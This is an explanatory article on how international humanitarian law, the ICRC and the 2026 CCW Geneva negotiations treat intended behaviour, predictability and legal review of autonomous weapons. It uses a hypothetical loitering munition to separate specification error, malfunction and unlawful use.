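# Intended behaviour and malfunction in autonomous weapons

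## What does it mean for an autonomous weapon to behave as intended?

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Simple ones, such as mines, are old. Newer ones circle over a battlefield looking for radars or vehicles, or shoot down incoming missiles faster than a human gunner could react. Since 2013 officials, scholars and campaigners have debated how to regulate them, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 governments agreed to open a path towards an international agreement on autonomous weapons, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

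Most machines are not built to kill, so if a lift or a delivery robot kills someone, investigators can treat the death as evidence that something went wrong. A death from an autonomous weapon's strike is much weaker evidence of failure, because the weapon may have worked perfectly. It is also possible that a broken sensor steered it into the wrong vehicle, that the designers described the target badly, or that a commander launched it somewhere it should never have gone. These cases look alike from a distance, since in each one the weapon registers a match, the warhead detonates and people die. To tell them apart, investigators need a standard to compare the strike with, and they may reach different conclusions depending on which of several possible standards they use.

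### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) found no internationally agreed definition and used roughly the one above. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses much the same wording in a later paper with the same main title, first published in October 2025.

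Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human action to select and strike a target. It can happen at launch or at another time. For example, a ship may carry a gun for years before its crew switches on the automatic mode. Once activated, the weapon strikes when sensor readings match a target profile, which is a generalised set of features, such as a shape or a heat or radar signature, that represents a kind of target. Because the profile does not identify a particular object, the person who activates the weapon generally will not know which object it will hit, or exactly when and where. This uncertainty is part of the design and distinguishes these weapons from a missile that a pilot has locked onto a chosen tank. The pilot picked the missile's target, and the ICRC does not count the missile as autonomous merely because it steers itself.

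Several weapons already in service fit the definition. Close-in weapon systems are rapid-fire guns, usually on ships, that detect incoming missiles and shoot them down. Active protection systems do a similar job for armoured vehicles. Loitering munitions are small aircraft with a warhead that circle over an area, and some can select a target and dive on it without an operator choosing it. Mines that go off at the presence or touch of a person or vehicle also fit the definition. The ICRC calls them rudimentary autonomous weapons, and states agreed rules for naval mines in 1907.

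The puzzle about intended behaviour is older than machine learning and, as the mine shows, can arise without a computer. A pressure plate that fires under the weight of a vehicle applies a target profile with only one feature, weight, and a loaded school bus fits that profile as well as an army lorry does. Machine learning adds other difficulties, chiefly that users may be unable to explain or predict the software's output.

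According to the ICRC, armed forces now typically use autonomous weapons other than mines against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. The ICRC also sees these practices becoming less restrictive as militaries develop swarms and loitering munitions for attack and widen the range of targets.

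States came closer to a shared definition in September 2026, when the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report by consensus. Paragraph 25 covers any set of weapons and other technology that can, without an operator's intervention, find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which makes killing part of the description. The group's chair said in a session transcribed by the United Nations that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose.

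In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that, under the paragraph, the combination of components that counts as the weapon can shift with circumstances. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, one node may find the target today and another tomorrow, so nobody can necessarily say in advance what the weapon will consist of. It is hard to check a strike against the designer's specification if no one designed that particular combination.

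### The rules a strike must meet

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how wars are fought. Its main rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Many of these rules are also customary law, which binds states that are not party to the treaty.

Under the principle of distinction, fighters may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars qualify by nature. A hotel full of troops qualifies by use, and stops qualifying some time after the troops leave. People's status can change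 too. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and combatants gain protection as soon as they surrender or a wound leaves them defenceless.

Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Some civilian deaths are therefore lawful. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so an attack is judged by what the attacker could reasonably foresee, and a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

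The rules on precautions in attack are more practical. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. In the ICRC's view, an autonomous weapon's speed does not excuse attackers from these duties. The rules may require an attacker to use a weapon that a person could stop in time, if that choice is feasible and would spare civilians.

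IHL also prohibits indiscriminate weapons and, separately, indiscriminate attacks. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in the normal or expected circumstances of its use, its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. An indiscriminate attack can involve a legal weapon. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that strikes a certain type of enemy troop carrier. Activating it is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the user does not know what else might trigger it.

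Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins. The ICRC holds that each engagement counts as an attack and begins at activation, since no further human action is needed after that. This demanding reading requires whoever activates the weapon to judge in advance every strike that might follow, across the whole area and period of operation, and to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The rival view is that an attack starts only when an object triggers the weapon, but the legal assessment would then be due when there may be nobody present to make it.

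### Four standards for one strike

A strike can meet or miss the designer's specification, the use that legal reviewers approved, the commander's intention at activation, and the law.

The specification is the technical description of what should set the weapon off and what should happen next. A departure from it, caused by, for example, a broken sensor or a coding fault, is a malfunction in the narrow sense. But a weapon can meet its specification and still produce a result nobody wanted. The ICRC describes a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over for military use, in a place where fleeing civilians drive trucks of a similar shape. Suppose the weapon detects one of the civilians' trucks, correctly matches it to the profile and destroys it. No part failed, but there was a specification error, a fault in what the designers told the weapon to do. AI researchers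 use a related term, alignment failure, for a system that competently pursues something other than what its designers or users intended, because of how they specified its objective or how the system learned it.

A weapons review, the legal examination that parties to Additional Protocol I must carry out on a new weapon, establishes the approved use. It assesses the weapon in its normal or expected use, but commanders can use it in other ways and still get a good result. Suppose reviewers approve a close-in gun for warships on the open sea, and an officer under rocket fire mounts one on the roof of a barracks at the edge of a town. The gun shoots down the next rocket. It has worked as specified and the officer has got the intended result. There may well have been no breach of the rules on attacks, although the reviewers never considered where shells that missed would land.

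The commander's intention is the hardest of the four to pin down, partly because it concerns a kind of target and partly because the same intention can be described in different ways. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a time and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Suppose a commander activates a weapon with a profile of that bus while the soldiers are on board, and an hour later the weapon destroys it with commuters inside. The strike met the commander's intention to hit this bus but not the intention to hit a troop transport, because the bus was a civilian object when the warhead went off. Buses tend to return to civilian service, and whether the commander broke the law depends on whether the change was reasonably foreseeable.

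An attack can also satisfy the rule of distinction when the weapon malfunctions. Suppose a faulty heat sensor sends a munition built to destroy mobile radars into an enemy tank, miles from any civilian. The tank was outside the weapon's approved use and the commander did not have it in mind, but it was a lawful target because a tank is a military objective by nature. The ICRC's reading still leaves open whether the commander knew enough about what could set the weapon off to activate it lawfully.

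The phrase "worked as intended" can refer to any of the first three standards. An engineer probably means the specification, an official may mean the approved use, and an officer may mean the order. A strike can meet all three standards and still be unlawful.

### An example: the air-defence hunter

A hypothetical weapon helps to distinguish the standards. It is a loitering munition that spends two hours searching a 20 km by 20 km square for one type of tracked air-defence vehicle, using shape and heat to identify it. The vehicle is a crewed missile launcher with its own radar. Three documents govern the launch.

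| Document | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Specification | The munition circles over the assigned square and tests each vehicle in view. An image classifier, trained on pictures of the vehicle type, checks the shape. An infrared sensor with a fixed threshold checks for a warm engine. The munition dives on the first vehicle that passes both tests. An operator can cancel the attack while the radio link holds. After two hours without a match, the munition disarms itself and lands. |
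| Approval | Commanders may use the munition against this vehicle type only, in open country where they have good reason to believe that no civilians are present, over an area of at most 20 km by 20 km, for at most two hours and with one strike per munition. |
| Order | Launch one munition at dawn into the marked square and destroy an enemy vehicle of this type, so that aircraft can cross the area later that morning. |

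The limits in the approval follow a list in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft by the Geneva expert group that the group's final report has replaced. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.

The munition counts as an autonomous weapon even though a person chose what it should look for. According to the understanding the chair recorded in Geneva, a weapon meets the definition if people give it a class of targets and the system determines which members of that class to strike. The chair distinguished this from a case where the people planning the attack have themselves identified a particular group of targets, such as one formation.

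The vehicle is a relatively easy target for an autonomous weapon. It is a military objective by nature, the only kind of target the ICRC thinks a treaty should allow such weapons to strike. If the strike succeeds, the crew will probably die, which would be an expected result of the order and not a sign of a fault.

Still, one can see before launch that the three documents do not quite fit together. The order concerns enemy vehicles, but the profile has no feature for ownership, so it would also match a vehicle of the same type that the commander's own side had captured. The approval depends on the absence of civilians, but neither of the munition's two tests checks for them, so the commander has to establish their absence at dawn, across 400 square kilometres and for the next two hours.

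## What does predictability mean in the law of war and the Geneva talks?

No treaty of international humanitarian law defines predictability or lists it as a requirement for weapons. Still, anyone who activates an autonomous weapon relies on a prediction of what it will do. In September 2026, in the last week of the Geneva expert group's work, governments argued at length about whether to include the word in their text. Its ambiguity made this harder to settle, because "predictable" has at least three meanings and a weapon can be predictable in one sense but not another.

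### Three meanings of the word

An engineer who calls a weapon predictable probably means that its technical performance is stable, so that it does in the field what it did in tests, and about as often. This is close to reliability, which is how consistently a weapon performs its specified function under stated conditions. A commander needs to know what the weapon will do at a particular place and time, and to whom. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Arthur Holland Michel's 2020 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical from operational predictability along these lines. It treats understandability, or how well people can grasp why a system does what it does, as a separate matter.

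A weapon can be predictable in one of the first two senses but not the other. A landmine's pressure plate works the same way year after year, so the mine has high technical predictability, but the soldier who buries it doesn't know which vehicle will reach it first. Conversely, a missile with an erratic seeker has low technical predictability, but if its crew fires it into a stretch of sea containing only enemy warships, they know it will hit a warship or nothing.

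The air-defence hunter is a hypothetical munition that searches a 20 km by 20 km square for one type of tracked launcher. Suppose that in every series of tests it mistakes a civilian excavator for the launcher 2% of the time. If it flies past *n* excavators before it meets a launcher, and each look is independent of the others, the chance that it attacks an excavator is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That chance is zero if it passes no excavators, about 10% if it passes five, and about 64% if it passes 50. An engineer can vouch for the 2% rate because it is stable across tests, but estimating *n* requires knowledge of the square.

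The third meaning is legal foreseeability. The law judges an attacker by what a reasonable person in the same position, with the same information, would have anticipated. If the commander's own maps show a large building site in the square and the commander never looks at them, a strike on an excavator there was foreseeable, even though the commander did not predict it. If a construction convoy drives into the square without warning, an equally bad result may have been unforeseeable. Tests of the weapon cannot settle whether a result was foreseeable, because that depends partly on what somebody ought to have known.

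When a strike goes wrong, each meaning of predictability calls for a different investigation. If the hunter has started to confuse excavators with launchers 30% of the time, investigators should look for a malfunction. If the rate is still 2% and the hunter has destroyed an excavator, there may be nothing to repair, and they should ask instead what the commander knew about the square. Saying that a weapon "behaved unpredictably" is therefore not very informative without saying which kind of prediction failed.

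### The ICRC's argument

The ICRC believes that some autonomous weapons are so unpredictable that existing law already prohibits them. Its argument starts with the rules on attacks, which bind people. Some duties of precaution, for example, apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine can compare sensor readings with a profile, but the ICRC holds that only a human can determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody need act after activation, a person has to make that determination beforehand. This is one reason the ICRC treats activation as the start of the attack. It supports this with the CCW's protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

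On this reading, the user has to judge every strike that might follow, not just the one they hope for. The ICRC thinks people can do this only if strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small.

For the hunter, the commander would need a list of everything in the square that might pass the shape and heat tests, including enemy launchers, captured launchers, and perhaps excavators or a launcher whose crew is trying to surrender. Making this list is difficult but possible if somebody knows what the classifier responds to. If the classifier learned its own features from pictures and its makers cannot say what those features are, the commander cannot complete the list and activates the weapon without knowing what it might attack. The ICRC says that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing".

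The ICRC argues that an opaque weapon is indiscriminate by nature, because its users can neither direct it at a specific military objective nor limit its effects. This is a more serious charge than carelessness, because it would make the weapon itself illegal and not just one launch.

The ICRC applies the argument in particular to weapons that continue to learn during an attack and to complex swarms. A weapon that is still learning may come to use force in circumstances and ways that its user did not foresee. In a complex swarm, many machines react to one another, and the group may behave in ways that nobody programmed into any member. The ICRC says that predictions about such swarms have to rest on probability distributions tied to the inputs expected from the environment, and it finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. It concludes that these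 weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

The demand for explanation is one weak point in the ICRC's view. Suppose engineers have tested an opaque classifier on hundreds of thousands of images from the exact terrain and season in which an army will use it, and have measured how often it confuses each kind of vehicle with a launcher. No one can explain any single output, but the commander has decent grounds for anticipating the effects, and "blind firing" seems the wrong description. A defender of the ICRC's view could answer that the measurements hold only for conditions like those in the tests, and that without an explanation the commander can't tell which differences matter, such as whether fresh snow would change the error rates. This is a good reason to want explanations as a means to prediction, but it doesn't show that a weapon with well-measured effects breaks the law merely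 because its workings are obscure.

### Don't all weapons have probabilistic effects?

A natural reply to the ICRC is that every weapon is unpredictable to some degree, since shells scatter, fuses fail and pilots misread the ground. Türkiye's delegate made a similar point in Geneva on 3 September 2026, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate called absolute predictability an unrealistic technical standard for learning systems and warned that the draft, read literally, might require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, "human operator or otherwise".

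The reply works against the view that a weapon is indiscriminate merely because its effects are probabilistic, since that would make artillery illegal. Some ICRC statements about swarms come close to that view. But there are real differences between a shell and an autonomous weapon.

When a gunner aims at a point, shells fall around it in a pattern the gunner can look up, so the uncertainty is about how far they will land from a place a person chose. When an autonomous weapon searches an area for a target, much of the uncertainty is about which object it will select, and that depends on what happens to be in the area. The weapon may accurately hit the wrong vehicle, 15 km from where the commander expected the strike.

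The pattern also has to hold in the conditions of use. The ICRC points out that weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because the enemy tries to deceive and hack them and they can interact with each other in unforeseen ways. An error rate measured on a test range may be of little use to a commander when the enemy has built decoys. The problem is worse if the weapon learns during the attack, because the software choosing the target has changed since it passed the tests. Wear in a gun barrel also changes the scatter of shells, but it happens slowly and crews can measure it.

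Errors can also occur together. Suppose an army launches 100 autonomous munitions, each with a 2% chance of striking the wrong vehicle. If the errors are independent, about two munitions will strike the wrong vehicle, and practically never more than ten. But the munitions share one classifier. If all the errors come from a single condition, say a low sun that occurs on 2% of mornings, then all 100 will strike the wrong vehicle on those mornings and none will on the others. The average is the same in both cases, so a commander who knows only the average has not anticipated that all 100 could err at once.

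The ICRC's argument is therefore strongest for weapons whose effects nobody can assign probabilities to for the place and time of the attack. This clearly includes a weapon that can change what it counts as a target during an attack, with no limit on the change, but not one that only learns to correct for wind. The claim about swarms is weaker because the law is concerned with effects, and a swarm's effects may be easy to forecast even when its movements are impossible to forecast. For example, its makers might restrict it to large warships and its crew might release it far from any other shipping. The ICRC says only that unpredictable weapons would "likely" be indiscriminate, and the treaty ban it proposes covers weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Both sides therefore accept some uncertainty but disagree about how much.

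### From "anticipated" to "predictable"

The GGE on LAWS rolling text, the expert group's December 2025 draft, avoids the problem by leaving out the word "predictable", along with "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". Instead, it prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires in the circumstances of their use.

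This is predictability in the operational sense. The ban depends on the weapon's effects in the particular circumstances, not on how steadily the machine performs, so the same weapon could be legal at sea and illegal in a town. The clause does not specify how well those effects must be anticipated. It refers to IHL, which has no separate rule on the matter, so a government that thinks the existing law is lenient can read the ban leniently.

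Two other passages in the December text express the same idea less strictly. States should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon's use can "adequately" anticipate and control its effects, partly through limits on area, time and targets. They should also ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This is milder than the ICRC's position, since a weapon could apparently keep learning within those parameters.

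The draft report of July 2026 added a clause, 39(c), on the four missing terms: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit became paragraph 32. In its August working paper, the ICRC urged governments to keep both provisions, arguing that together they put into practice the existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks.

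UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists several versions of the text from that summer. The paragraph numbers changed as the chair added and removed material, so a quotation from "paragraph 39" is of little use without a date.

| Text | Ban on effects that users cannot anticipate | Clause on predictability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Part III, paragraph 2 | None |
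| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | Paragraph 32 | 39(c): the functions that identify, select and engage targets should be adequately predictable and reliable; also covers traceability and explainability |
| Text under debate, 2 September 2026 | Paragraph 32 | 40(c): all four ideas, but without "adequately" |
| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | Paragraph 32 | 39(c): "adequately" before "reliable"; "predictable" and "traceable" with no qualifier; "explainable" gone |

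### The September debate

On 2 September the British delegate told the group that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, according to the United Nations transcript of that day's session. They are technical terms that governments and international bodies already use in statements on responsible AI. The delegate was particularly worried about "traceable". Some governments seemed to think it meant tracing a strike back to an accountable person, whereas engineers use it for the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs. Britain thought the engineering meaning was so close to explainability that the text could use that term instead.

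In a joint statement, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS), an observer organisation, agreed that predictability is not a separate legal requirement in IHL but argued that existing duties depend on it. Attackers must take precautions and weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and they can do neither unless they can foresee the effects of the attack.

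The two positions are compatible, because Britain was talking about the word and the two institutes about the substance. The institutes also doubted that a list of labels in one clause was the best approach, and proposed spreading the content across the text. They thought that paragraph 32 already covered predictability, since anticipating a weapon's effects essentially means predicting them. The passages on testing and bias covered reliability, and those on what people must understand covered explainability. Only traceability was not properly covered, so they suggested adding a request that states keep records, such as operational logs, to let them review how a weapon had functioned. They said this change would preserve the substance even if governments failed to agree on the clause.

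Their approach helps anyone who later has to investigate a strike. A duty to keep logs is clearer to an army than a duty to have a "traceable" weapon, which might mean keeping logs, documenting training data, or recording who gave the order.

Other governments wanted to keep the words but soften them. France proposed restoring "adequately" or "sufficiently" to the clause, and Australia, Singapore and Japan agreed. Australia's delegate explained that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with IHL. On this reading, the adverb weakens the clause but also ties the amount of predictability required to a purpose, so a weapon used in a crowded harbour would need more of it than the same weapon on the open ocean. Singapore noted that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, were still asking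 what standard of predictability and reliability the clause required. Ukraine, which is fighting a war, found the clause less puzzling. Its delegate said that it reflected "ordinary common sense" and that any responsible user or commander would want a reliable and predictable system.

The chair's revised draft appeared the next morning. It restored "adequately" only before "reliable" and moved "predictable" to a later part of the sentence, where no qualifier applied. This change prompted Türkiye's warning about impossible guarantees. The Turkish delegate asked for "adequately", "reasonably" or "to the extent feasible" before "predictable" as well. The draft also dropped "explainable" and kept "traceable", the opposite of what Britain had suggested.

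The United States went further than Türkiye and said it would prefer to delete 39(c), though it was willing to work on the wording. It also asked for the text to state the purpose of the whole group of measures around 39(c), which in its view is compliance with IHL. Israel supported deletion because it was unclear what precise standards the terms set or how they related to the law, and it singled out "traceable".

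Pakistan's delegate wanted to keep both "predictable" and "traceable". The delegate accepted that nobody could achieve absolute predictability and was open to a qualifier, but argued that people must be able to anticipate a system's behaviour and effects, and that states could not ensure accountability without traceability. Switzerland asked how an attacker could comply with IHL, for example in estimating collateral damage, without being able to predict the weapon's effects. Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Panama and Peru also opposed deletion, and several of them regretted the loss of "explainable".

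These governments disagreed less on the main point than the argument suggests, because no one who spoke asked for certainty. They disagreed more over whether predictability should matter apart from compliance with IHL. The United States wanted the text to say that compliance was its only purpose, which would mean that a weapon needs only as much predictability as the law already demands. Switzerland was willing to consider wording that tied the measures more closely to the law, but pointed out that they were recommendations, introduced by "should", and that states ought to be free to go beyond IHL where a measure served other purposes.

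A representative of the University of Nottingham proposed the missing definitions. Reliability would be the probability that a weapon functions correctly and has its anticipated effects. Predictability would mean reliably anticipating the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. These definitions are clearer than anything in the draft, but oddly they include effects only under reliability, even though the ban in paragraph 32 concerns only effects.

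In that session Russia concentrated on the prohibitions and did not attack the predictability clause. It wanted to change the prohibitions' opening words from "it is prohibited" to "must not be used", and called the change stylistic. Norway's delegate agreed that the two versions amounted to more or less the same rule, but wanted an explicit prohibition because many governments hoped for a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Russia also proposed adding a passage from the group's 2019 report to paragraph 32. Under that passage, those who design, develop, test and deploy the weapons must consider the risk of civilian casualties, and should consider other risks as appropriate, such as unintended engagements and loss of control of the system. South Korea liked the passage but thought it belonged elsewhere. This was a reasonable view, because a duty to consider a risk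 is much weaker than a ban on using a weapon whose effects one can't anticipate.

The United States also raised what it called long-standing technical concerns about paragraph 32 and the next one. It said that both overlapped with neighbouring paragraphs and that it would want significant edits. With one day left, the chair set the two paragraphs and 39(c) aside for further talks.

### What the group adopted

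The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on the evening of 4 September. Only that document is authoritative on the final wording. The draft of 3 September is not a reliable source for the agreed text, because paragraphs 32 and 39(c) were still in dispute when the last recorded debate on them ended, and governments finished the negotiation in informal meetings.

The paragraph numbers show that the text kept changing. On 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate referred to the paragraph on legal reviews of weapons as paragraph 37. It had been paragraph 38 a day earlier, so the group had cut or merged another paragraph that came before it.

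The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the result the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", an idea kept from the December 2025 text. He also mentioned prohibitions in general terms, but did not say whether the ban in paragraph 32 had kept its wording, and did not mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. On this account, the adopted text is firmest about understanding. Understanding differs from prediction, as the example of the opaque but well-tested classifier shows, but people who understand what a weapon might do in different circumstances can at least prepare for it.

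At the same meeting Austria called the outcome well below its expectations. It complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of changes, some of them fundamental, that a few delegations had put forward at the last minute. One of the deleted paragraphs would have told states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. It was already missing from the revised draft of 3 September, and Cuba, Germany, New Zealand and others regretted its loss. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but gave governments a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations.

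The report is not a treaty, since the mandate was for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Türkiye put on record that the elements create no new obligations and that "must" in the text reflects only the duties each state already has. It added that its agreement did not mean it accepted these passages as settled customary law. On that reading, the text would not change the degree of foresight required of a Turkish commander. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

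### The November 2026 Review Conference

The expert group had recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Many governments went further, with over 100 states pushing for a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. The attempt to agree on a mandate for a binding treaty collapsed shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November.

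The conference adopted a weaker mandate for states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. The New Indian Express noted that most states favoured a binding agreement, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

The Geneva talks require consensus on wording too, so the United States and Israel can still keep the words "predictable" and "traceable" out of the new instrument, and Pakistan or Switzerland can refuse to accept an instrument that omits them.

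## What does a legal weapons review approve?

Before a commander activates an autonomous weapon, a government lawyer should have considered whether anyone may use it at all, and under what conditions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The lawyer assesses a type of weapon and a way of using it, often years before any battle, and does not approve particular strikes.

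More than 170 states are party to the protocol. Buchan, a professor of international law, finds it hard to say in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) whether Article 36 also binds the remaining states as customary law. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol but review their weapons anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects custom. According to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), the duty arguably applies to every state, since no state may use illegal weapons and a responsible state would check its weapons. Buchan accepts a narrower version of this argument, under which all states must check a weapon against IHL before fielding it, but not necessarily earlier or against other branches of law.

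### From proposal to decision

In Buchan's view, a state must review a weapon as soon as it starts to study it, though a fairly light review is enough at that stage. The ICRC recommends further reviews as engineers build and test prototypes, and always before the state signs a production contract. Early review saves money, because a state may otherwise spend years developing a weapon it can't lawfully use. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review and can't rely on assurances from the manufacturer or another government. Even a second-hand weapon counts as "new" if it is new to that state.

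The review covers more than the warhead. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a targeting sensor installed in a missile system belongs in the review of that system. Israel's Iron Dome detects incoming rockets, predicts where they will land and fires interceptors at the dangerous ones. Buchan goes further than the two states and regards all of Iron Dome as one weapon system, because an unbroken chain runs from identifying the target to engaging it. By the same reasoning, a state can't approve an autonomous weapon's airframe and warhead and leave out the software that picks the target. Buchan also counts the use of drone swarms as a method of warfare that needs review, which suggests that approving the individual drone isn't enough.

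The lawyer then needs evidence. The ICRC's list starts with a full technical description of the weapon, its intended targets and how it does its damage. It also includes the targeting mechanism's accuracy, reliability and failure rates, the area the weapon covers, and whether users can limit its effects in time and space. Reviewers should also have medical evidence about wounds and studies of environmental damage. The ICRC thinks they should have the power to order tests, and should consult military, technical, medical and environmental experts. Some states have standing committees for reviews, but Article 36 also allows a single official, or even a commander with a legal adviser, to carry them out. Buchan doubts that people on a battlefield would have the technical knowledge to review an AI weapon.

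Once the file is complete, the reviewer first checks whether any rule bans the specific weapon. Such rules include the bans on poison, chemical and biological weapons, and blinding lasers. An autonomous weapon with a chemical payload would fail at this step. If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules, which prohibit weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate, and weapons that may be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. The reviewer also considers the state's other obligations, such as those under human rights law.

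The ICRC and Buchan disagree about a further step, which applies the Martens clause. This clause, which appears in several treaties, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no agreement covers a case. The ICRC thinks a weapon that no existing rule covers could fail review on this ground alone. Buchan thinks that state practice doesn't support this and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules. The disagreement could determine whether some autonomous weapons pass review, because a reviewer who believes that no machine should select a human target, however accurate it is, would probably have to rely on the clause.

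The reviewer can approve the weapon, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. In the ICRC's view, a refusal should legally stop development. Conditions can restrict how soldiers use the weapon or require engineers to change it first. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer might approve only for use against structures and vehicles with nobody in or near them. Such restrictions should go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures, since soldiers are unlikely to read the legal opinion.

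### Normal or expected use

The reviewer judges the weapon in its "normal or expected use", a phrase from the ICRC's commentary on the protocol. A state does not have to analyse "all possible misuses of a weapon", because people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. A rifle passes its review even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it.

This limit gives armies less leeway than it may seem, because normal use depends on more than the designer's intentions. According to the ICRC's guide, a weapon's legality also depends on how the armed forces expect to use it on the battlefield, so reviewers should look at doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement. If an officer under fire improvises by mounting the naval close-in gun on the roof of a barracks at the edge of a town, the reviewers need not have foreseen it. But if the army then issues a manual on rooftop guns, firing over towns becomes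 an expected use, which the approval for the open sea doesn't cover. To decide whether a strike was misuse, investigators therefore have to read the approval and find out how the army actually used the weapon.

### Does expected use include malfunction?

The commentary's remark about misuse does not settle whether a weapon's foreseeable faults are part of its expected use. One can argue that they are not, because a malfunction departs from the specification and so nobody expects it on a given occasion. Every weapon fails sometimes, and reviewers would never finish if they had to consider each conceivable fault. Article 36 also concerns legality, and Buchan points out that it does not require a technical review of a weapon's efficiency. On this view, engineers deal with the faults and the lawyer may assume that the weapon works.

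Misuse is somebody's choice, and the law can deal with that person. Malfunction, however, is part of normal use, because a soldier who follows every instruction will still encounter the weapon's faults at whatever rate they occur. The ICRC's list of evidence supports this view, since asking for failure rates or the sensitivity of unexploded ordnance would make little sense if the reviewer could assume that the weapon never failed. In its later paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC calls reliability in selecting targets critical to whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature.

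The number of launches also matters. Suppose a guidance fault makes the air-defence hunter dive on a random warm object once in every 1,000 flights. A commander who launches one munition may reasonably consider this remote, but the reviewer is approving the type. If the army expects to launch 5,000 of them over the weapon's service life and the faults are independent, the reviewer should expect about five such dives. The chance of at least one is over 99%, so it is hard to call such a dive unexpected.

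The case for including faults is therefore stronger, at least where somebody can estimate how often they occur. The reviewer would have to consider that rate, but the hunter could still pass its review. A fault that nobody could have discovered is different, although the ICRC's guide calls for a new review when evidence of it emerges.

Two other kinds of error are easy to confuse with malfunction. The first occurs when the hunter's classifier mistakes 2% of excavators for launchers. Nothing has broken, so the reviewer has to consider this error on either view. The second is caused by enemy deception. Buchan mentions that someone could alter the appearance of a school bus so that a weapon identifies it as a military transport. In that case, the user has not misused the weapon, and all its parts work. Since armies buy weapons to use against people who will try to defeat them, it seems reasonable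 to count some deception among the expected circumstances of use.

### When the weapon selects the target

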